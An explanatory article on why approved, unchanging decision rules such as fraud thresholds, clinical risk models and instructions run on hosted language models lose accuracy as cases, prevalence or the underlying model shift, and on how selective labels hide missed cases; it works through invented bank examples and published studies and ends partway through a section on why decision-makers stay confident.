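# Why locked decision rules go wrong when the environment changes, and how to re-check them

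## What a locked decision rule is and what its approval shows

A decision rule turns the information about a case into an action. It can be a threshold on a score, a checklist, a trained statistical model or a written instruction. Organisations rely on such rules where cases arrive faster than people can judge them one by one, as with card payments, medical scans and commands that a software agent is about to run. Usually someone tests the rule, someone with authority approves it, and it then runs as approved. A rule that stays unchanged after approval is a *locked rule*. Organisations lock rules mainly so that people know what they have approved. But the cases keep changing, so a rule that was accurate when approved can become inaccurate.

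A rule *flags* a case by selecting it for action or investigation. A *label* is the verified truth about a case, and *validation* is a test of the rule on labelled cases before approval.

In payment screening, the rule scores each card payment and the bank stops the ones it flags. The label, fraudulent or legitimate, comes later. Probabl's fraud detection tutorial, *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, builds its example around this delay, since the system has to accept or reject a payment before anyone can observe the outcome. The bank validates the rule by running it on past payments whose outcomes it already has.

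A medical example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a worked example. Flagging a patient means recommending advanced rather than conservative surgery, and the label is whether the tumour was malignant. The developers built ADNEX on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study validated it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

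Some AI systems also store approved rules for reuse. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Google Cloud that corrects the output of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools). The reference version processes invoices. When an expert notices a recurring error and explains it in ordinary language, the software turns the explanation into a rule with explicit conditions. It tests the rule for side effects on other cases before the expert approves it. After approval, the rule applies to every invoice that meets the conditions, and the software checks those conditions without using a language model. Here the flag is the match between an invoice and the rule's conditions, and the label is the correct treatment of the invoice.

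A *re-check* is a new test of a locked rule on current cases. *Re-attestation* is the formal decision that follows, to renew, restrict or withdraw the approval. A bank might label a batch of this month's payments, after which its risk committee decides whether the rule keeps running. A hospital might compare ADNEX's estimates with last year's diagnoses before its surgeons continue to rely on the estimates. For the invoice rules, an expert could run the stored corrections on recent invoices and then sign the corrections again or delete them.

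*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) uses "attestation" in a similar sense, to mean that an assessor verifies that an AI system meets stated requirements and issues formal proof, such as a certificate. It is often unclear how long the proof remains valid. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, proposes that an approval document declare which events end its validity, what time limit applies regardless of events, and who is responsible for starting the revalidation. It claims that no current AI governance instrument includes such a declaration.

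AI systems that store approvals can easily omit the re-check. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for command permissions in the coding agent Codex, explains that when a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex saves it as a rule and stops asking for approval in future runs. A rule can include examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex tests whenever it loads the rule. These tests help check the rule's wording, but they cannot detect whether a command that was harmless when the user allowed it has since become dangerous.

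In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that carry stored information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving the information and 87 with validating it. The survey found almost no system that re-validates a stored procedure when reusing it. *CRAFT* (2026), on a robot agent that remembers earlier answers, does include a staleness rule for a remembered "yes" that predates a change in the governing rule.

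### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Once its label is known, a case falls into one of four groups. Here, a "bad" case is one that the rule is meant to find. A true positive is a bad case that the rule flagged, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless case that it flagged. A false negative, or miss, is a bad case that the rule did not flag, and a true negative is a harmless case that it did not flag.

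In an invented example, a bank's rule screens 100,000 payments a month. The *prevalence*, the share of payments that are bad, is 1%. The rule's *sensitivity*, the share of bad payments it flags, is 80%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless payments it flags, is 2%.

| | Bad | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Passed over | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

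The investigators therefore receive 2,780 cases, of which 800 are bad. The share of flagged cases that are bad is the *precision* (in medicine, the positive predictive value), and here it is 800 / 2,780, or 28.8%. Seven flags in ten are false alarms, although the rule flags only one harmless payment in fifty. Harmless payments are so much more common that 2% of them outnumber 80% of the bad ones. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

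precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so they do not depend on the mix of bad and harmless cases. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with the mix. The bank can calculate precision by investigating only the payments it flagged. To calculate sensitivity, it must also know about the 200 bad payments it missed, which make up about one in every 486 of the payments it let through.

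Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the rule classifies correctly, is a poor summary of this table. The rule's accuracy is 97.8%, but a rule that flagged nothing would score 99%. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy an "improper" measure at most thresholds that matter in practice, meaning that a model with the correct probabilities can score lower than one with wrong probabilities.

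### Where the threshold comes from

Many rules first estimate the probability that a case is bad and then flag every case at or above a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that one should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the case is bad, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and measure both against a correct decision, which then costs nothing. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Passing it over has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

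(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, which is the same as p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Doctors often use this threshold with ADNEX, and so accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Reasonable people differ about the ratio. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5%, which accepts up to 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which accepts up to three for every two.

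At the same cost ratio, a precision of 28.8% need not be a defect. If a false alarm costs the bank one unit and a miss costs nine, the month's errors cost 1,980 + 1,800 = 3,780 units, compared with 9,000 units without the rule. The 10% threshold applies to the weakest case worth flagging, while precision is an average over all flagged cases, including much stronger ones.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in customer annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment at about 3.8%. This means it can be sensible to refuse a large payment that is very probably legitimate.

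All of this assumes that the predicted probabilities are right. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cases with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should turn out bad. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91, so it gives a randomly chosen malignant tumour a higher estimate than a randomly chosen benign one 91% of the time. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, but no patient would then reach the 10% threshold. A locked threshold also fixes a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss became only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should rise to 20%, even if the cases had not changed.

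### What validation establishes

A validation result shows how well a rule performed in one population at one time. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for medical researchers, calls the term "validation" ill defined and warns that people may wrongly take a "validated" model as approved for clinical use.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on the population that supplied its development data, from external validation, which tests it on patients from another place or period. External validation is more demanding, but they call a single one "only a snapshot". One of their examples is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. Pooled across the cohorts, observed deaths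 were 65% of the predicted number, but the plausible range for a new cohort was 23% to 189%. A hospital that had tested the model only on its own patients could have found that it predicted far too many deaths or far too few, and either finding might have been correct for that hospital.

Chance adds to the uncertainty. The same paper cites a rule of thumb that external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If one payment in a hundred is bad, the bank would need to label about 10,000 to 20,000 randomly chosen payments to find that many. Even with 100 bad payments, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

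A validation also covers only the task that was tested. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss a system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with high sensitivity in a retrospective test. They accept the result as support for that detection task. They say the claim that the system can guide referrals or treatment in a particular clinic needs its own evidence, as does any extension to other populations, time periods or ways of working.

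Locking a rule keeps it fixed, but the conditions it was tested under can still change. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report an analysis of 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, in which EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated mortality. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older on average, which raises predicted risk, and the researchers noted improvements in anaesthetic and surgical care. The model's ability to rank patients by risk showed no steady decline over the period, so a reviewer who looked only at ranking would have found little wrong.

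Brecker and colleagues note that early approaches to AI assessment assumed that nobody alters the model after the assessment and that the distribution of the data does not change. Locking the model ensures only the first.

### Locked rules and rules that keep learning

The technical sense of "locked" comes from medical regulation. A 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers all qualify. A model trained on data is therefore locked if nobody retrains it. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA divides this process into a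 learning stage, in which the algorithm works out a change from new data, and an update, in which the new version goes into use. After the update, the same patient data may produce a different result.

Most of the AI devices that the agency had authorised by then were locked, and manufacturers would probably have needed a new review to change the algorithm. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019) calls the resulting dilemma the "update problem". After finding a product safe and effective, the regulator must decide whether to authorise only the version it examined or also let the product keep learning. The evidence for a locked product always concerns the rule in use, but it may not apply to the patients the product is now used on. A product that keeps learning may adapt better to those patients, but the evidence in its file describes an earlier version, and it may also have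 learned something wrong.

A third arrangement lets a rule change only in discrete, tested steps. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI agent that decides bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug act alike in the body. A developer proposes new settings or a new decision rule, and a validator runs each version's rule. This protects users only if the agent follows the rule that the validator tested. In simulated studies, the agent's tools, without the language model, reached the rule's decision in all 900 cases. The full agent did so in all 14 of its cases, which is a small number, but in most of them a slip would have changed the decision. Between updates, however, each version is a locked rule, and the studies it receives can still drift away from those the validator tested it on.

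## How a changed environment makes an unchanged rule wrong

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a rule was validated on and the cases it is now used on. *Performance drift* is a change over time in how well an unchanged rule performs. Shift is the usual cause of drift, but some shifts do little harm, and some make a rule look better than it is.

### The expected loss of a fixed rule

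Let x stand for the information about a case, y for its label and d(x) for the action that the rule takes. The rule's expected loss at time t is its average cost per case,

L_t = Σ P_t(x, y) × cost(d(x), y).

The sum runs over every combination of information and label, and P_t(x, y) is the share of current cases with that combination. Locking the rule fixes d, so if the costs of errors also stay the same, L_t can change only when P_t changes.

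For the bank's payment rule, the sum has two terms that are not zero, one for false alarms and one for misses:

L = (1 − π) × f × c_FP + π × (1 − s) × c_FN.

A miss is still nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the figures at approval give the same 3,780 units per 100,000 payments as before.

Statisticians split the joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs, P(x), but not the chance that a case with given inputs is bad, P(y | x). Label shift changes the prevalence of bad cases, P(y), but not what bad and harmless cases look like, P(x | y). Concept drift changes the relation between input and label, P(y | x). The table shows an invented example of each, per 100,000 payments.

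| | Bad payments | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 1,000 | 80% | 2.0% | 28.8% | 3,780 |
| More foreign payments | 1,500 | 76.7% | 3.0% | 28.0% | 6,110 |
| Half as much fraud | 500 | 80% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 2,890 |
| Fraud moves to other payments | 1,000 | 50% | 2.3% | 18.0% | 6,780 |

Suppose that when the rule was approved, 10,000 of the payments went abroad and 90,000 were domestic. The rule did worse on foreign payments, catching 395 of 550 frauds and stopping 1,080 honest payments. Among domestic payments, it caught 405 of 450 frauds and stopped 900 honest payments. Foreign payments then double to 20,000 and domestic ones fall to 80,000. The rule still treats each payment the same way, and a payment with given features is still as likely to be fraudulent. But more of the payments are now foreign, where the rule does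 worse, so errors cost 62% more. Precision hardly changes, so a bank that monitored only precision would not notice the increase.

In the last row, fraudsters switch from a type of payment that the rule flags to one that it doesn't, while honest customers do the reverse. The bank sees the same mix of payments, and the rule still flags 2,780 of them, but only 500 of those are fraudulent, down from 800. Moving the threshold cannot fully fix this, because the scores now rank the payments in the wrong order.

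The categories overlap. Halving the amount of fraud also lowers the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent, so it changes P(y | x) too. But in that case, a single correction factor fixes every score.

Mukundan and colleagues name demographic change, policy adaptation and measurement practices among the causes of distribution shift. Changes in measurement are easy to overlook. If a hospital buys a laboratory analyser that reads slightly high, the inputs to a risk model change even though the patients have not.

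### When prevalence falls by half

Suppose fraud falls from 1% to 0.5% of payments, while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. The rule now flags 400 of the 500 fraudulent payments and 1,990 of the 99,500 honest ones. Its precision is 400 / 2,390, or 16.7%, down from 28.8%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate have not changed. Investigators review only 14% fewer payments but find half as many frauds.

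The total cost of errors also falls, from 3,780 to 2,890 units, even though the rule saves less than it did. Without the rule, the smaller amount of fraud would have cost 4,500 units, so the rule now saves 1,610 units a month, compared with 5,220 at approval.

The scores are also wrong now. If the model was calibrated at the old prevalence π and the new prevalence is π′, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected odds:

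new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

The correction factor here is about 0.4975. A score of 10% corresponds to old odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying these by the factor gives new odds of about 0.055, or a true risk of about 5.2%. The locked rule still stops a payment with this score, at an expected cost of 0.95 units, although letting it through would have an expected cost of 0.47. The true risk now reaches 10% only at a score of about 18.3%, so the rule loses money, on average, on every payment it stops with a score between 10% and 18.3%. The order of the payments stays the same, so the AUROC would not reveal the problem.

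A rise in prevalence, by contrast, raises precision. If fraud doubled to 2% of payments, precision would rise to 44.9%. A bank that judged the rule by its precision would think the rule had improved, even though missed frauds would have doubled from 200 to 400.

The same arithmetic can make a validation result misleading from the first day of use. Developers often add extra bad cases to a test set because a random sample would contain very few. If half the bank's test payments had been fraudulent, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have given a precision of 97.6%. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, warn that predictive values from such enriched test sets may not apply directly to routine practice.

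### The CAN score of the Veterans Health Administration

A falling prevalence explains most of the drift in a rule that covers more than five million people. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studies the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find high-risk patients. The score estimates a veteran's chance of hospitalisation or death within 90 days, using a logistic regression, a formula that weights each input and turns the total into a probability. The agency trained version 2.5 on 2016 records and began using it in January 2019.

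Kolla and colleagues kept the original coefficients and recalculated the score for all veterans enrolled in primary care. They took the last score of each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with outcomes up to the following March. This gave 27,787,152 observations on 7,215,711 veterans. The agency converts the probabilities into percentile ranks. In their main analysis, the researchers counted the top tenth as high-risk, a cut-off the agency uses in several of its operations.

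Between the first and the last of these cohorts, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points). The false positive rate rose by 0.34 points, from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues multiplied this rise by the number of veterans without the outcome in the final cohort, which gave 18,288 additional false positives in a single annual scoring. Overall accuracy and the AUROC were stable, although the predicted risks had become miscalibrated in the highest-risk groups. Between 2016 and 2018, no measure showed significant drift.

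The published shares of true and false positives and negatives make it possible to follow the rule year by year.

| December of | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 48.4% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 48.2% | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 47.4% | 8.5% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 50.2% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 48.0% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

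Sensitivity stayed near 48% while prevalence fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the rule always flags about a tenth of the veterans, its precision is roughly sensitivity × prevalence / 0.1. If sensitivity had stayed at exactly 48.4%, precision would still have fallen to about 14.4%, so worse ranking accounts for very little of the four-point loss in precision.

The percentile cut-off made the loss of precision slightly larger. When the outcome becomes rarer, a percentile rule still flags the same number of veterans, so more of those it flags will not have the outcome. With a fixed false positive rate, precision would have fallen only to about 14.9%.

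Kolla and colleagues link the most pronounced changes to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. They compared 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, and the largest drop in precision came between those two periods, from 18.4% in the December 2018 cohort to 15.7% in the December 2019 cohort. The later cohort's outcomes ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic had just begun to disrupt American hospitals, so something else probably lowered the recorded outcome rate too. Kolla and colleagues mention better data and new diagnostic criteria among the general reasons prevalence can change, but the study does not establish which of them applied. Each veteran also had only one score per year, so changes within a year cannot be detected.

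Nineteen of the model's inputs also changed markedly, mostly between 2019 and 2020, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital admissions and laboratory results. The researchers retrained the model on 2016 data without the inputs they had linked to the drift, but the drift did not shrink. That is the expected result of a fall in prevalence, which reduces precision whichever inputs a model uses.

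The drift also affected a measure of the quality of care. Several of the agency's offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among the veterans who had a visit rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. Some veterans counted as false positives may still have needed the visit, because a person can need palliative care without going to hospital or dying within 90 days.

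### What a model's age explains

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested whether models get worse with age even when nothing dramatic happens to the data. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time, and divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training. They report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

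The researchers chose data without abrupt changes and models that performed well at first, so the result shows that good early performance does not guarantee good performance later. It does not show that 91% of deployed rules fail. The researchers gave no minimum increase in error that counted as degradation. All the models predicted quantities, such as the length of a delay, so none of the results concerns flags or thresholds. The datasets were also not independent, since 15 came from US airports and 11 from shares in the same stock index.

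A fixed model's expected error changes only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon that data drift alone cannot explain, mainly because two models can age very differently on the same data. In one case, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model stayed accurate. But the same shift can harm one model and spare another, so this difference does not show that a model can get worse without any shift. The shift may not be visible in the outcomes alone, which can look smooth while their relation to the inputs changes.

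In some of the models, errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. A rule validated in summer could therefore perform badly in winter and recover by the next summer, which its age alone would not predict.

### Drift over time and failure at a new site

Showing performance drift requires comparing the same rule's performance at the same site at two times. A rule can also perform poorly from its first day at a new site, as the Epic Sepsis Model did, because that site's patients or records differ from those used in development. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, built the model to warn clinicians of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection. The company developed it using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

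Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about 12% of whom had sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the developer's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

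The gap between these figures reflects differences in method as well as the new site. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the developer had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's intervention. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the two groups defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Because place, period and label all differed, and the study contains no earlier result for the same hospital, it cannot show that the model had become worse over time.

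A later study gives better evidence that the site matters. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the model at four US health systems, using the same clinical definition of sepsis throughout. The original version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems. The newer version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after each system had tuned it on its own past patients.

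To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the newer version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's scale from 0 to 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. At the thresholds that caught 60%, precision ranged from 13% to 26%. A hospital therefore needs to test a rule locally before using it, although that test does not protect it against later drift.

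### Rules that change their own cases

Some shifts happen because a rule is in use. In terms of the loss formula, P_t then depends on d.

People may change their behaviour to avoid a rule. If the bank stops every payment above $1,000 to a new recipient, fraudsters who discover the rule can send two payments of $600 instead, and the rule's sensitivity falls. Honest customers may also start to split payments after the bank has stopped one of theirs, so splitting alone does not prove fraud. Validation on past payments cannot detect these changes, because people start avoiding the rule only once it is in use. The risk depends on whether people can learn how the rule works and gain by evading it. A tumour does not change in response to its ADNEX estimate, but fraudsters can learn about the bank's rule from each payment it refuses.

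The same dependence arises in conversations with a language model. Mukundan and colleagues point out that what a user writes next may depend on the model's earlier responses and the interface's design. A log of past conversations therefore does not establish what users will write to a different system.

A rule's interventions can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines this effect with simulations on intensive-care records. In an invented example, a hospital's rule flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without early treatment. Treatment prevents this in 30 of them, so the records show only 10 deteriorating. The rule appears to have a precision of 10%, although it was right about 40 patients. A hospital that relied on that figure might withdraw a rule that was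 preventing 30 emergencies. Interventions can also make a rule look more accurate than it is. If a bank refuses a loan to a struggling firm and the refusal makes the firm insolvent, the outcome seems to confirm the prediction.

Adam and colleagues simulated models that developers repeatedly retrain on the altered outcomes. When clinicians fully trusted the model, its false positive rate grew with each update. A locked rule avoids this loop, but its outcome records can still be misleading.

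The outcome rate dropped between the December 2018 and December 2019 cohorts, when CAN version 2.5 came into use. A rough check suggests that preventive care prompted by the scores was not the main reason. If such care had prevented many hospitalisations, bad outcomes should have fallen most among the flagged veterans, but they fell by about 15% in that group and 24% among the rest.

### A hosted model that changes beneath a fixed instruction

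So far, d has stayed fixed while the cases changed. But when the rule is a written instruction carried out by a language model on a provider's servers, d can change even if nobody edits the text, because the provider can change the model. Suppose an insurer approves an instruction to flag claims with inconsistent dates. After a change to the model, the same instruction may produce different flags on exactly the same claims, which could raise the insurer's expected loss. Such a rule is not locked under the FDA's definition, which requires the same result for the same input.

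*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. The change may be to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or to other parts of the service, such as a safety filter, the provider's hidden instructions or the system that routes requests. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offer dated or versioned identifiers, but only five document a fixed snapshot that customers can select. Two publish a central list showing which snapshot each general model name currently points to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. No provider published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the one in its safety documents. The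 review covered disclosure and did not measure how often behaviour changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often the language models behind APIs change. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, or piece of text. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour, recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and looked for sudden shifts in the averages. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, or 0.86 per service per year. They found none among OpenAI's 19 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed a particular change, but Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a change, but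 it can't show whether the model's answers have become less accurate.

Selecting a fixed snapshot reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) concludes that keeping a model's weights fixed does not keep its behavior fixed. The study used a Claude model under an identifier whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update, yet the model's answers changed during the study. One component of the measured bias fell by half while a related one stayed the same, and the model began to refuse two questions.

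A model's behaviour can also change by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists lower accuracy, more refusals and badly formatted output among the effects that such changes can have on software built on a hosted model. Refusals and badly formatted output may matter as much to a decision rule as lower accuracy. If the insurer's software treats a refusal or an unreadable answer as "no flag", it could miss cases that should have been flagged.

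*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested GPT-4 on the same trial outcomes in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. Its agreement with the reference judgements, its sensitivity and its specificity (one minus the false positive rate) all differed significantly between the dates. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) points out that the name "GPT-4" covered several versions over those years. Zhang cites a fall in its accuracy on a task about prime numbers, from 84% to 51%, between its March and June 2023 snapshots.

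Updates can also improve performance. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* found that the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from a British medical examination rose from 88.0% to 93.7% between June 2023 and December 2024. But a higher average score does not show that an approved instruction still flags the right cases.

Newer comparisons over shorter periods give mixed results. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated the same simulated shopping choices, with the same prompt, in August and September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for products in the top row grew stronger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a test by Kirgis and colleagues that found a larger change. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart,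 through the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual decisions change. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), Gemini classified 7 of 12 mathematics tasks correctly on two occasions seven weeks apart, but some of its individual classifications changed. With only 12 tasks, these changes could be due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. Earlier work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument* found that versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent results in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated answers. Comparing two dates therefore requires knowing how much the answers vary on a single date.

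A fixed snapshot also lasts only as long as the provider offers it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) set out to repeat an audit of four models, but only one was still available under the same name. An organisation using one of the other three would have had to move its approved instruction to a model on which nobody had validated it.

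## Why the outcomes of flagged cases do not show what the rule misses

The bank investigates only the payments it stops, so it doesn't find out whether the ones it let through were fraudulent. It therefore has *selective labels*, which exist only for cases that an earlier decision selected, here the rule's decision to flag a payment. These labels can show how often the rule's flags are right but not how many fraudulent payments it missed, so the rule can lose half its sensitivity while the bank's records look normal.

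### Which cases receive labels

Flagged cases receive labels in fraud screening, and so do cases where police search people in the street. In an example from *Bias In, Bias Out* (2020), police may learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if an officer acts.

In lending, by contrast, only accepted applicants receive labels, because a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) gives two similar cases. A court cannot observe whether a defendant it keeps in jail would have returned for trial, and an employer cannot observe how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

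In an invented example, a lender receives 10,000 applications and refuses 2,000 of them as too risky. Of the 8,000 people who get a loan, 400 default. The rule flags applicants by refusing them, and a bad case is an applicant who would default, so the lender knows that the rule missed 400 bad cases. But it does not know how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. The rule's sensitivity could be anywhere from zero, if none of them would have, to 2,000 / 2,400, or 83%, if all of them would have.

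| | Fraud screening | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging means | Stopping the payment | Refusing the loan |
| Labels exist for | Flagged cases | Cases passed over |
| Hidden errors | Misses | False alarms |
| Labels give | Precision | Share of accepted applicants who default |
| Labels do not give | Sensitivity, false positive rate, prevalence | Precision, sensitivity, false positive rate, prevalence |

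A fraud rule can therefore become too lax, or a lending rule too strict, without the bank or lender noticing. If a lender retrains its model only on accepted applicants, the next version will also lack data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

### A new kind of fraud that leaves the records unchanged

At approval, the bank's rule flagged 2,780 of 100,000 payments a month and caught 800 of 1,000 frauds. Suppose a new kind of fraud then adds 1,000 fraudulent payments a month, while the total stays at 100,000. The rule flags only 2% of the new frauds and also 2% of honest payments, so it does not distinguish between them.

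The rule now catches 800 of the old frauds and 20 of the new ones. It also flags 2% of the 98,000 honest payments, or 1,960.

| | At approval | With the new fraud | Can the bank see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 2,780 | 2,780 | Yes |
| Frauds caught | 800 | 820 | Yes |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 1,960 | Yes |
| Precision | 28.8% | 29.5% | Yes |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 1,180 | No |
| Prevalence | 1% | 2% | No |
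| Sensitivity | 80% | 41% | No |
| Cost of errors | 3,780 | 12,580 | No |

If a miss is still nine times as bad as a false alarm, the bank's errors now cost more than three times as much. Yet every figure the bank can see is the same as before or slightly better. Even the 20 extra frauds would not stand out, because the monthly number typically varies by about 25 by chance.

The labels give the bank only the product of prevalence and sensitivity. It caught 820 frauds among 100,000 payments, so

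π × s = 0.82%.

A prevalence of 2% and a sensitivity of 41% give this product, but so do a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 82%. The bank's records would therefore look the same if fraud had stayed at its old level and the rule had improved a little.

Some new fraud does affect the outcomes of flagged cases. When fraudsters moved from payments that the rule flags to payments that it does not, precision fell to 18%, which the bank could have noticed. The new fraud here does not lower precision because it adds to the old fraud, which the rule still catches.

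Real banks also hear about some of the fraud they miss, because customers dispute payments they did not make. But customers may overlook small payments, and nobody complains about a card issued to an invented person. The example applies to fraud that people never report, or report only months later.

Hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model could likewise check whether patients with alerts had sepsis, but this did not show how many cases the model missed. The Michigan researchers could count the missed cases because they also looked for sepsis in patients without an alert.

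### Why the people in charge stay confident

Selective labels also affect what people learn from experience. In *Confidence in Judgment*, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) asked why people remain confident in judgements that are often poor. They argued that someone who selects people or cases usually sees only how the selected ones turn out. An employer sees how new hires perform but does not find out which rejected candidates would have done well.

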